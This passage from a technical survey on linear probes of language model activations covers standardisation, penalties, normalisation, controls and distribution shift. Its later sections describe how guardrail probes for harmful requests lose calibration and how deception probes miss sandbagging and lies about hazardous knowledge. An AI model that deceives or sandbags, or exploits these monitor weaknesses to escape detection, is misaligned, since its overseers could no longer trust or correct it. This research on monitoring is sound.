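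The main reasons to standardise are to make probes easier to fit and compare. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) found that the variances of individual coordinates differed substantially between layers. These differences could make probes harder to fit at some layers than at others, and so make their accuracies less comparable, so they standardised the coordinates. Plain gradient descent fits the weight along a principal direction at a rate proportional to the variance along that direction. In the birth-year activations, a direction with as little variance as the ridge probe's would take about 6,700 times as many steps to fit as the direction with the most variance. Theodoridis and colleagues also point out that standardisation cannot change whether a flat boundary can separate two classes.

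Standardisation also makes a given λ more comparable across layers, because it gives every coordinate a variance of one. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use it in *RAPTOR* so that a few high-variance coordinates do not dominate the choice of penalty. Standardisation matters most for heavily penalised probes, whose weights are nearly proportional to each coordinate's covariance with the target. Without it, a coordinate with a standard deviation of 500 and a chance correlation of 0.03 with a target of variance one has a covariance of 15 with that target, compared with 1 for coordinate A in the example.

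Activations with large norms can distort standardisation. If a coordinate equals 2,000 at 1% of tokens and has a standard deviation of 1 among the rest, its overall standard deviation is about 199. Dividing by 199 leaves ordinary tokens with a standard deviation of 0.005 on that coordinate, so a penalised probe will make little use of the coordinate for those tokens. The scaling should therefore be based on the kind of tokens the probe will be used on.

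### When one direction has nearly all the variance

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that massive activations put between 70% and 99.9% of the variance along the first principal component in the middle layers of ten language models. Leaving out the first token reduced this share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 99.9% to 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. In an early layer of Qwen3-8B, removing the 0.8% of activations with norms above five times the median reduced the share from 99.7% to 2.9%. Filtering by norm can therefore work where dropping the first token does not.

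This direction badly distorts the evaluation of sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild each activation from a few directions, called features, in a large learned set. They are usually scored by the share of variance that the reconstruction explains. For Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component. If that component has a share p of the variance and the autoencoder rebuilds it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the total variance understates the error on the remaining variance by a factor of about 1/(1 − p).

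The dominant component also made the apparently important features unreliable across training runs. Many different combinations of features can rebuild it, with their other parts cancelling out. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no match in a second training run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. When Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders with the component removed and added it back to the output, the share of the top 50 features that recurred in the affected models rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

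Delisle and Tan trained logistic probes for text content on activations averaged over up to 64 tokens, using four tasks on sentiment, news topic and emotion. Removing the first component changed the average accuracy by at most 0.17 percentage points in any of eight models. Probes that read only that component scored 38% to 40%, compared with about 35% for guessing. Probes on 20 autoencoder features did about equally well whether the autoencoder had been trained with or without the component, with average differences below one point. These results fit the formula for ridge weights, which gives a high-variance direction little weight if it has little covariance with the target. A probe's accuracy also depends on the labels, while an autoencoder's score weights every direction by its variance.

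The dominant direction can still matter for other targets. In ridge regressions on Llama-3.1-8B, removing it reduced the share of variance predicted in a token's position from 0.95 to 0.74, which makes sense because massive activations in that model occur mainly at the first token. For the model's uncertainty about the next token, removing the direction raised the share from 0.62 to 0.78. Those regressions standardised the inputs and chose the penalty by cross-validation, so these steps do not always prevent a dominant direction from making a probe worse.

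### Choosing the penalty

Gao and colleagues designed RAPTOR, a procedure for fitting logistic probes, to give accurate and stable directions for steering. It standardises the activations with training-set statistics, tries 100 penalties and keeps the one with the highest accuracy on a validation set, choosing the heavier penalty in a tie. It then refits the probe on the training and validation data together and divides each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation to convert the weights back to the original activation space.

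The logistic probes needed some penalty. In 152 of 168 cases (six datasets at 28 layers each), a flat boundary separated the training classes perfectly, so an unpenalised logistic probe would have had no finite solution.

Gao and colleagues tested the procedure on six language models and six datasets. At the layer with the best validation accuracy, the tuned probe averaged 86.6% accuracy on test data, compared with 83.6% for a fixed light penalty and 82.7% for the mean difference. Tuning added 3 to 8 points over the fixed penalty on hate speech but almost nothing on statements about cities, where every method scored about 98% or more.

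To measure stability, they refitted each probe 20 times, dropping a random 20% of the training and validation data each time, and calculated the average cosine between the resulting directions. The median over 18 combinations of model and dataset was 0.90 (an angle of about 26°) for the tuned probe, 0.81 (about 36°) for the fixed penalty and 0.99 (about 8°) for the mean difference. Any two refits shared about 80% of their examples, so fits to separate datasets would probably agree less.

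The mean difference was the most stable of these three methods but the least accurate, so stability does not show that a direction is right. If a large group of spikes pulls the mean difference away from the class difference, dropping a random fifth of the examples will leave most of the spikes in place, and the direction will barely change.

Gao and colleagues also analysed a simplified model in which tuning for accuracy improves the direction too. Let a be the length of the weight vector's component along the true direction, and e the length of the rest. The cosine between probes fitted to separate samples is then roughly

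a² / (a² + e²)

For a given true signal, accuracy also depends only on the ratio a/e, so a penalty that raises one raises the other. But in this model, activations are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. When variances differ, an error along a low-variance direction can greatly change the probe's direction without affecting its accuracy, as in the small transformer.

The validation examples also have to differ in content from the training examples. On a dataset of factual claims, RAPTOR beat a more complex method, xRFM, by 1.94 points when claims about the same subject could appear in both the training and test sets. When Gao and colleagues kept each subject in a single set, the difference was 0.01 points. A penalty chosen on near-copies of the training examples is likely to be too weak, because details the probe has memorised still help it classify those copies.

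For a detector, a sensible choice is the heaviest penalty that achieves the best validation score, with related examples kept in the same split. A claim about the direction the model itself uses needs more evidence. Researchers should fit the probe over a wide range of penalties, on both original and standardised activations, and compare all the directions in the original space. If several fits score about equally well but point in different directions, interventions can help to choose between them, as long as the final direction is tested on prompts that were not used to select the penalty.

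## When the length of an activation carries the label

Length normalisation replaces each activation x with its direction, u = x / ‖x‖. This limits the influence of long activations on the probe's fit, but it also discards any information the norm contains about the label. The norm may be unrelated to the label, correlate with it through something else, such as the token's position, or encode the property being probed.

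### What normalisation changes

Uneven activation lengths can cause a negative to score higher than a positive on a probe. If positives have a cosine of 0.3 with the probe direction and negatives 0.1, a positive of length 10 scores 3 and a negative of length 40 scores 4. After normalisation, the positive scores 0.3 and the negative 0.1, which is the right order.

A probe on normalised activations calls x positive when

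w·x + b‖x‖ > 0

If the bias b is zero, a given weight vector w classifies every activation as it would without normalisation, although the scores and the fitted weights can differ. If b is not zero, the boundary in the original space is a cone around the probe direction instead of a flat surface. Unlike standardisation, normalisation can therefore change whether a linear probe can separate two classes. For example, if activations from two classes point in the same direction but have length 1 in one class and length 3 in the other, a linear probe can separate them perfectly until normalisation makes them identical.

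Discarding length is a reasonable default because the network's blocks largely discard it too. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) applies a model's final normalisation step to activations from middle layers. Confidence scores computed from the result helped predict whether the model's answer would be correct, so this predictive information did not depend on length.

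Some probes ignore length without a separate normalisation step. The cosine similarity probe in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) gives an activation the score

cos(x, μ₊) − cos(x, μ₋)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the class averages. This equals u·(μ₊/‖μ₊‖ − μ₋/‖μ₋‖), a linear probe on the normalised activation. Long training examples can still distort it if the averages come from raw activations. In the earlier example with one long negative among 100 activations, this probe would turn by 32°, compared with 45° for the ordinary mean difference and 0.6° for a mean difference computed after normalisation.

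### Three relations between norm and label

If the norm has nothing to do with the label, normalisation removes irrelevant variation and costs the probe little or nothing.

If the norm correlates with the label through a third variable, normalisation removes only part of the problem. In eight language models, Delisle and Tan found that the norm alone accounted for 17% to 26% of the variance in the logarithm of a token's position, but at most about 1% for the token's frequency. For surprisal, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability, the share ranged from 2% in GPT-2 to 32% in Llama-3.1-8B. These data included first tokens, whose extreme norms probably explain part of the relation. A probe could pick up such a relation if, for example, its positive examples came from later positions than its negative ones.

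The direction of an activation also contains information about its position in the text. Full activations predicted 92% to 99% of the variance in log position, and they still predicted 68% to 95% after Delisle and Tan removed the first principal component, which tracks the norm almost perfectly in Pythia-1.4B. This suggests that a normalised probe could still use position, although removing a component is not the same as normalising. The remedy is to choose positive and negative examples with similar positions, token types and text lengths.

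In the third case, normalisation deletes real signal. Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, studied static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of context. They found that a vector's squared norm encodes how much the word reveals about its neighbours. They measured this by the divergence

Σ p(c|w) log [p(c|w) / p(c)]

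summed over context words c, where p(c|w) is the frequency of c near the word w and p(c) is its overall frequency. A word such as "the" occurs near almost everything, so its divergence is small. The relation held after they removed the effect of word frequency, and the norm helped to identify keywords and proper nouns. *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (2024) cites several other studies in which less informative words had shorter vectors.

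A probe for proper nouns on such embeddings could lose accuracy after normalisation. Oyama and colleagues argue that their theory extends to language models, but the norm at a middle layer may not mean the same thing, since spike tokens have large norms whatever their content.

### Comparing raw, normalised and norm-only probes

A simple test is to fit three probes on the same training and test split: one on the raw activations, one on the normalised activations and one on the norm alone. The table gives the likely interpretation of each pattern of results.

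| Raw | Normalised | Norm only | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Equally good | Chance | The direction carries the label |
| Good | Equally good | Above chance | The norm tracks the label, but the direction carries enough information without it |
| Good | Worse | Above chance | The norm adds information that a linear probe cannot get from the direction |
| Poor | Better | Chance | Uneven lengths were harming the raw probe |
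| Chance | Chance | Above chance | A linear probe misses information carried by length |

A norm-only probe could score above chance because of position, text length or the property itself. The test does not show which, so such a result needs further controls.

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, ran this test on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using four datasets that covered truthfulness (TruthfulQA), toxicity (CivilComments) and sentiment (SST-2 and IMDB). The accuracies below are averaged over the datasets. The norm spread is the standard deviation of the norm divided by its mean, measured at the last token of prompts from ten text collections, at a layer three quarters of the way through each model.

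| Model | Norm spread | Raw | Normalised | Norm only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 6.0% | 81.2% | 81.3% | 51.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 7.7% | 77.3% | 77.6% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2% | 82.4% | 82.2% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.8% | 86.5% | 86.6% | 53.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% | 86.7% | 86.5% | 52.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7% | 67.6% | 67.2% | 49.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.8% | 88.3% | 88.4% | 48.8% |

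Normalising the activations changed probe accuracy by less than one percentage point in all 28 combinations of model and dataset. Probes trained on the norm alone scored between 45% and 58%. Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that the direction of the activation carries these concepts, even in Gemma, where norms vary most.

This is good evidence for these properties, but only one of the seven models, Gemma, is a demanding test of normalisation. In the other six, norms at the last token varied by only 6% to 9%, so dividing by them could hardly change the probe. Gemma's raw probes were weak, at 58% to 75%. The datasets also cover only three kinds of property, so length could still matter in a probe for uncertainty or rare words, for example.

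Results for the last token may not apply to probes trained on every token. When Aparin and Gaintseva pooled all prompt tokens, the spread in norms rose to between 100% and 479%, largely because the first tokens have very different norms from the rest. The spread also depends on the text. In Gemma, the spread at the last token was 17% for biomedical questions and 88% for scientific papers.

A linear probe on the norm alone can only set a threshold, so it would fail to separate a class of medium-length activations from a class that contains both short and long ones. Adding the squared norm as a second input would let the probe separate them.

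### Controlling for norm and confidence

When the norm correlates with the label, a researcher can ask how much of a probe's success remains after accounting for the norm and other simple quantities. Partial correlation is one way to do this. For a probe score s, a target y and one control z, it is

(r_sy − r_sz r_yz) / √((1 − r_sz²)(1 − r_yz²))

where each r is an ordinary correlation between two of the quantities. Suppose the score has a correlation of 0.5 with the target and −0.6 with the model's confidence, while the target has a correlation of −0.7 with confidence. The partial correlation is only 0.14, so most of the original 0.5 reflected confidence. The same result comes from predicting s and y separately from z by linear regression, then correlating the two sets of errors. This version works for any number of controls.

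*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) used partial correlation to test what probes reveal about a language model's loss on each token, or surprisal, in order to find errors that the model's output does not already signal. Carmichael measured confidence as the probability the model gave its most likely next token, and converted every quantity to ranks before computing the correlations.

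| Controls | GPT-2 (124M) | Qwen2.5-7B | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.514 | 0.650 | 0.175 |
| Norm | 0.514 | 0.646 | 0.212 |
| Confidence | 0.289 | 0.236 | 0.092 |
| Confidence and norm | 0.289 | 0.240 | 0.107 |
| Confidence, norm and entropy | 0.211 | 0.103 | 0.035 |

In all three models, confidence accounted for much of the correlation and the norm for almost none. Across 14 models, controlling for both removed 60% of the raw correlation on average. In Pythia-410M, controlling for the norm raised the correlation, which can happen when a control is related to the target in a way that hides part of the probe's signal.

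Carmichael's training method limits what this result shows about norms. Carmichael first predicted each token's loss from confidence and norm, then trained the probe to identify tokens whose loss was higher than predicted. Because the prediction already accounted for the norm, using the norm would have helped the probe little. A probe trained directly on the loss might use it more.

#### What partial correlation cannot remove

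Partial correlation removes only what the controls measure. The probability of the top token is an incomplete measure of confidence because it doesn't reflect how the model spreads the remaining probability over other tokens. Entropy depends on the whole distribution, and adding it as a control reduced the GPT-2 correlation from 0.289 to 0.211. Some of the signal that remained after the first two controls therefore came from the shape of the output distribution.

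Controlling for the norm with rank correlation can also miss curved relations. If loss were high for both very short and very long activations, its rank correlation with the norm could be zero, and the control would remove almost nothing. Carmichael checked for this by training a small neural network to predict the loss from confidence and norm, then controlling for that prediction. The GPT-2 correlation was still 0.319, so a curved relation with these two quantities did not explain the remaining signal.

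When controls overlap, it is hard to tell how much of the signal each one explains. In another analysis, Carmichael controlled for confidence, entropy, token frequency and the activation's distance from the average. Together these explained about 67% of the raw signal, but the share attributed to confidence ranged from −2% to 26%, depending on the order in which the controls were added. Researchers can also control for too much. If the norm itself carries the property, controlling for it removes the signal they want to measure.

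Comparing matched examples avoids some of these problems. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests whether activations predict the correctness of an answer before the model gives it. Longer solutions and less confident ones are wrong more often, so a probe has to predict correctness better than length and confidence do. Early in the reasoning, question difficulty also predicted errors. Once the baseline included difficulty, the activations added little in comparisons across different questions. They could still distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question, since difficulty was then equal. Matching answers on norm or position would control for those quantities in the same way, but not for others.

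### When the label depends on distance from a centre

A linear probe can fail completely even though the activations contain the label. In a 2026 interpretability puzzle, a small network detected eight properties of short texts, such as whether they mentioned food or a country, with over 95% accuracy on each. Linear probes on a hidden layer with 64 coordinates had AUROCs of at least 0.995 for seven of the properties. For country, the AUROC was 0.49, no better than guessing, while a small neural network trained on the same activations reached 0.99.

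Along one axis, the activations of texts that mentioned a country were near the centre of the data, and those of other texts were further out on both sides. Suppose the positives are split equally between −1 and +1 on this axis, and the negatives equally between −3 and +3. Both classes average zero, so the coordinate has zero covariance with the label, and mean-difference, least-squares and ridge probes all give the axis no weight. Any linear score along the axis puts half the negatives above all the positives and half below them, for an AUROC of 0.5. Squaring the coordinate gives 1 for every positive and 9 for every negative, so a single threshold separates the classes perfectly.

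In the puzzle, the axis had a cosine of 0.87 with the direction for food. The sign of an activation's coordinate along this direction showed whether the text mentioned food, and its size showed whether the text mentioned a country. The two labels were statistically independent, so a correlation between them did not cause the overlap.

Several simple features recovered part or all of the country label:

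| Feature | AUROC for country |
|---|---|
| Linear score | 0.49 |
| Norm, with shorter activations scored higher | 0.79 |
| Squares and products of the first two principal coordinates | 0.86 |
| Squares and products of the first eight principal coordinates | 0.97 |
| Square of the coordinate along the food direction | 0.98 |

The norm worked only partly, because it adds up the squares of all 64 coordinates, most of which had little to do with the country label. It also measures distance from zero, which may not be the centre of the data. Measuring distance from the average activation fixes the centring problem but still includes all 64 coordinates.

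A quadratic probe, which uses the coordinates and their squares and products, is practical if it is limited to a few principal directions. Eight directions give 44 features, whereas all 4,096 coordinates of a Llama-2-7B activation would give more than eight million. Restricting the probe to high-variance directions can miss a label encoded along a low-variance direction, so the squared scores of probes for other properties, such as food here, are also worth testing.

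The puzzle shows that a trained network can store a label in this way, but it gives little evidence of how often large language models do so. Because such storage is possible, a linear probe's failure does not prove that the information is absent.

### When to normalise and what to report

A researcher should normalise activations if their norms vary substantially, the norm alone predicts the label no better than chance on held-out data, and the normalised probe does at least as well as the raw one. If the norms vary by only a few per cent, normalising should barely change the probe.

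If the norm alone predicts the label, the researcher should check whether token type, position, text length or confidence explains the relation. If one of them does, the researcher should match the classes on it and refit all three probes, because normalisation alone may leave the same information in the activation's direction. If the relation remains, the norm may carry the property. A probe can then take the normalised activation and the logarithm of its norm as separate inputs, which keeps the norm available and shows its contribution separately. If both the raw and the normalised probe perform at chance, the distance and squared features are worth trying before concluding that the property cannot be decoded.

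Normalisation also changes the effect of a ridge penalty. If activations have a typical length of 100, a probe on the normalised activations needs weights about 100 times as large to produce the same scores, which makes the penalty about 10,000 times as large. The researcher should choose the penalty strength λ separately for raw and normalised activations, or multiply every normalised activation by the average training norm. Otherwise, a drop in accuracy could come from the heavier penalty rather than the loss of length information.

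A report on the probe should give all three held-out scores, the spread of norms in each class, and the tokens the activations came from. If the researcher used controls, the report should give the correlation before and after each one. It should also state whether the researcher normalised the activations before or after subtracting their average, because the two orders produce different directions.

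## Probes on data unlike their training data

A held-out test set usually comes from the same source as the training set, so a good held-out score is weak evidence that a probe will work on texts from elsewhere. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between a probe's training data and the data they later apply it to. Some shifts preserve the probe's ranking of examples but leave the threshold in the wrong place, which is easy to fix by moving the threshold. Other shifts damage the ranking itself, which moving the threshold can't fix.

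### Kinds of shift

If a probe's scores are normally distributed within each class, its AUROC depends on one ratio:

AUROC = Φ(s / √2), where s = w·(μ₊ − μ₋) / √(wᵀΣw)

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, μ₊ and μ₋ are the class averages on the new data, and Σ is the average of the two classes' covariance matrices. The ratio s is the gap between the two classes' average scores, divided by the typical spread of scores within a class. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) uses this textbook result to explain why some probes transfer between datasets.

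If the average activation moves by the same amount in both classes, every probe score moves by the same amount, so the gap between the classes relative to their spread, s, does not change. Doubling the length of every activation doubles both the gap and the spread, so s again stays the same. Neither change affects AUROC, but both can greatly change the share of examples above a fixed threshold. If only some activations become longer, the ranking can also get worse, because a negative example with a long activation may score higher than a positive example with a short one.

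A direction that varied little in training can also vary much more on new data. Suppose two classes differ by 2 along coordinate A, with a spread of 1 within each class. Coordinate B is unrelated to the label and has a spread of only 0.01. A probe with a weight of 1 on A and 5 on B has an AUROC of 0.92, the same as a probe that ignores B. If the spread along B rises to 1 on new data, the first probe's AUROC falls to 0.61, while the second's stays at 0.92. Least squares can produce such weights by fitting noise in low-variance directions, and a single mislabelled activation with a large norm can also produce them.

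A probe may also fail on new data because it relies on a cue that happened to correlate with the label in training, such as a particular phrasing. If the cue no longer correlates with the label, it only adds noise, and if the correlation reverses, AUROC can fall below 0.5. The network may also represent the property along a different direction in the new data, so the probe's weights no longer match it.

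| Change in the new data | Visible in AUROC? | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The average activation moves equally in both classes | No | Reset the threshold |
| All activations lengthen by the same factor | No | Reset the threshold or rescale the scores |
| Some activations lengthen more than others | Often | Length normalisation may help |
| A quiet direction becomes active | Yes, if the probe has weight on it | Refit with a heavier penalty or with examples that vary along it |
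| A cue disappears or reverses | Yes | Train on data in which the cue and the label come apart |
| The relation between activations and label changes | Yes | Train on labelled examples from the new data |

### When only the threshold fails

Suppose a probe's scores for harmless prompts are normally distributed and its threshold flags 1% of them. The threshold is then 2.33 standard deviations above the average score. If the average rises by one standard deviation, the probe flags 9% of harmless prompts. If the average stays the same but the standard deviation grows by half, it flags 6%.

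In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) found that failures of this size occur in practice when developers update a model. They froze probes for harmful requests at a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then ran the same prompts through updated versions of the models, so any shift came from the models rather than the text. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, and an existing rule that uses AUROC to detect outdated probes flagged none of the 18.

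Most of the damage came from changes in the average and spread of the scores. Shire and Kim registered 63 cases in advance, and these two numbers accounted for the new false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of them. Among the 22 cases in which the rate had changed, the figure was 77%. Resetting the threshold on harmless prompts brought the average rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. The prompts have to be representative, however. Shire and Kim describe a concurrent study in which a reset restored the rate only when the harmless inputs came from the population used to validate the original threshold.

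Shire and Kim tried a more elaborate repair, a ridge regression that mapped the updated model's activations back to the old model's, but it did worse. It preserved the AUROC, but the false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests.

Thresholds can also fail on new text even when the model is unchanged. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts whose harmless examples were written to contain alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"). A threshold that caught 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of those in OR-Bench, another collection, because harmful prompts received lower scores there. A lower threshold would catch more of them but would not fully fix the probes, which also separated harmful from harmless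 prompts less well on OR-Bench (AUROC of 0.67 to 0.84, compared with 0.88 to 0.93 on XSTest).

### Long prompts and long conversations

Google DeepMind researchers ran into several of these problems while developing probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). They trained the probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training data included short prompts and synthetic conversations of several turns, but no very long prompts. To make long test prompts, they put a request at the start or end of a large amount of code, or between parts of it. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They chose each probe's threshold on separate data, counting false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

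The simplest design, which scores every token with a linear probe and averages the scores, missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of long ones. Averaging explains much of the difference. If a harmful passage's 100 tokens each score 10 points above the rest, they raise the average by 1 point in a 1,000-token prompt but by only 0.001 points in a 900,000-token prompt.

Taking the maximum token score avoids this dilution, but longer harmless prompts can then score higher simply because they contain more tokens. If token scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 1,000 would typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 900,000 about 4.8. One tested design takes a moving average of the linear scores, which reduces the effect of a single odd token, and uses the highest value of that average. It caught nearly all long attacks but also flagged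 many harmless prompts.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Multi-turn harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
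| Rolling-window attention | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |

The attention probes pass each activation through a small neural network and learn how much weight to give each token. The rolling-window version computes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and uses the highest one. It handled long prompts nearly as well as the attention probe trained on them, without that probe's 22-fold increase in training cost.

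No probe design solved the multi-turn tests, in which harmful intent emerges gradually and the harmless conversations also discuss security. The rolling-window probe missed a quarter of the attacks, even though the training data included multi-turn examples. Each probe's error rates are for a single threshold, so the errors could come from poor ranking or a misplaced threshold. With a higher threshold, for instance, the moving-average probe might do much better on conversations.

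### Decodable in each dataset, but not by one probe

A probe can fail on new data even when the new activations contain the information. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes to predict whether a language model's answers were correct. They varied how closely the training data resembled the test data while keeping the amount of training data constant.

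Their measure tracks the quality of the remaining answers as the ones a probe rates least reliable are removed. It is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for a random one. The table gives the results for one of the more robust methods, a small neural network that takes middle-layer activations of Llama-3.1-8B as input.

| Training data | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.32 |
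| Many other datasets, from the same and different tasks | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |

On short answers, a baseline that needs no training, the probability the model gave its own answer, scored 0.57 and beat this probe under every shift. The baseline was useless on long answers.

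Stacey and colleagues found that linear probes still performed well when trained and tested on the same dataset. They conclude that the information remained but that its relation to the activations had changed. Part of the performance loss, however, came from how they measured correctness, which was mostly with an automatic score that compares an answer with a reference. When a language model judged the test answers instead, the probe trained on several datasets from a different task kept 71% of its original performance on short answers, compared with 56% under the automatic score.

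#### Separating style, topic and dataset

Two datasets usually differ in many ways, so a failed transfer between them does not show which difference mattered. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) tried to separate three of these differences. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a collection of US medical exam questions, and paired each with a right and a wrong answer. A language model rewrote every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's words, clinical shorthand and casual internet language. Logistic probes on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters then predicted whether an answer was correct.

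Probes trained on textbook-style questions had an average AUROC of 0.775 on new questions in that style. Their AUROC was 0.095 lower on the other three styles, 0.12 lower on the medical questions in MMLU (a general exam benchmark), and 0.21 lower on MedMCQA (a collection of Indian entrance exam questions). For separate probes, AUROC was only 0.03 lower on medical specialties left out of their training.

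The probes lose 0.095 when the style changes, about a third of their margin over chance, although Mishra and colleagues call them largely robust to style. The main figure uses the best layer for each style, picked on the test questions, and other ways of choosing the layer gave losses between 0.08 and 0.16. Style could therefore matter as much as moving to MMLU, though less than moving to MedMCQA.

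When a language model rewrote 100 MedMCQA questions to look like MedQA, the AUROC barely changed, from 0.561 to 0.559, so the question format did not cause the large drop on MedMCQA. By elimination, Mishra and colleagues suspect the way MedMCQA's wrong answers were written, but they did not test this directly. Training on all four styles raised AUROC by an average of 0.061 on the three non-textbook styles, which suggests that narrow training data caused part of the style loss.

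The probes' scores were also poor estimates of probability. Mishra and colleagues found an average gap of 0.341 between the predicted probability and the actual share of correct answers. Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve from scores to probabilities on labelled examples, reduced the gap to 0.135. It cannot improve a poor ranking, because a rising curve keeps the scores in the same order. The best cutoff for one of the models ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across the four styles, so no single cutoff would suit them all.

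#### A high AUROC from easy comparisons

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, asked two coding models to judge their own programs. Linear probes predicted either whether a program was correct or whether the model's verdict on it was correct. When the programming language changed, the scores of the probes for program correctness fell from 0.878 to 0.790 on Qwen3-Coder and from 0.859 to 0.693 on gpt-oss.

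The remaining AUROC overstates how useful these probes are for choosing a program. Each problem had several candidate programs, and a probe can get a good overall score by recognising easy problems, since most programs for those are correct. For pairs of programs written for the same problem, every method scored only 0.58 to 0.64 after a change of language.

Changing the benchmark hurt the verdict probes more. Campos and colleagues trained them on LiveCodeBench (algorithmic puzzles) and tested them on BigCodeBench (practical tasks). AUROC fell from 0.699 to 0.480 for Qwen3-Coder and from 0.829 to 0.478 for gpt-oss, leaving both slightly below chance.

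### Truth and deception probes

Truth probes can fail when a cue reverses between datasets. Marks and Tegmark trained a mean-difference probe on statements that one number is larger than another, then tested it on statements that one number is smaller than another. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeats the test with a classifier that uses only the wording. The classifier's accuracy was 0.00, probably because a large first number makes a statement more likely to be true in the first dataset and false in the second. The mean-difference probe scored 0.07 on Llama-2-13B, which suggests that it had learned much the same cue, and 0.55 on Llama-2-70B, which is close to chance.

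If two explanations fit all the training labels, more training data of the same kind cannot distinguish between them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which the true answer is always the one the model's instructions prescribe. A probe trained on these examples could track either the truth or what the instructions prescribe, and only examples where the two differ would show which.

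Good transfer between topics can be misleading. In *Rift* (2026), deception probes on a small Qwen model transferred perfectly between facts about geography, science and history, with an AUROC of 1.000 for all six pairings of training and test topic. But each topic had only 12 facts, and the format never changed, so a cue in the format could have produced the same result.

#### A shared signal that the probe missed

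Deception probes do much worse when the situation changes as well as the topic. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a logistic probe on role-playing scenarios with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on two datasets about insider trading and one about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. The AUROCs were 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606, compared with 0.87 to 0.95 for probes trained on those datasets.

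This could mean that the model represents each kind of deception differently, or that the role-playing probe relied on cues specific to role-play. To distinguish these explanations, Yoo and Skapars restricted the probe to a few principal components of the role-playing activations and still fitted its weights only on role-playing labels. With 8 to 15 well-chosen components, the AUROC rose from 0.706 to about 0.93 on the harder insider-trading dataset and from 0.606 to about 0.83 on sandbagging. The role-playing data therefore contained directions that were useful on other datasets, but the full probe gave too much weight to directions that were not.

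This result is an upper bound on what a user could achieve, because the search for components used labels from the test datasets. Choosing the components with the most variance did not work on the two harder datasets. In a version that used no test data, a language model read the examples at both ends of each component and judged whether the contrast would generalise. The 19 components it rated highest gave AUROCs of 0.881 and 0.662 on the same two datasets.

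#### Lies about knowledge

The newest results are in *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, November 2026), which tested probes on Liars' Bench, a collection of lies told by four language models. In its hardest dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question although it has shown elsewhere that it knows. The benchmark's own probe, on layer 20 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, had an AUROC of 0.12 on these lies, so it usually gave honest answers the higher deception score. A probe trained the same way on the model's middle layer ranked the lies well but flagged none of them at the benchmark's threshold, which flags 1% of answers to ordinary instructions.

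Al Zami and colleagues evaluated six detectors using a separate threshold for each dataset, set to flag 1% of its honest answers. Even then, no detector caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

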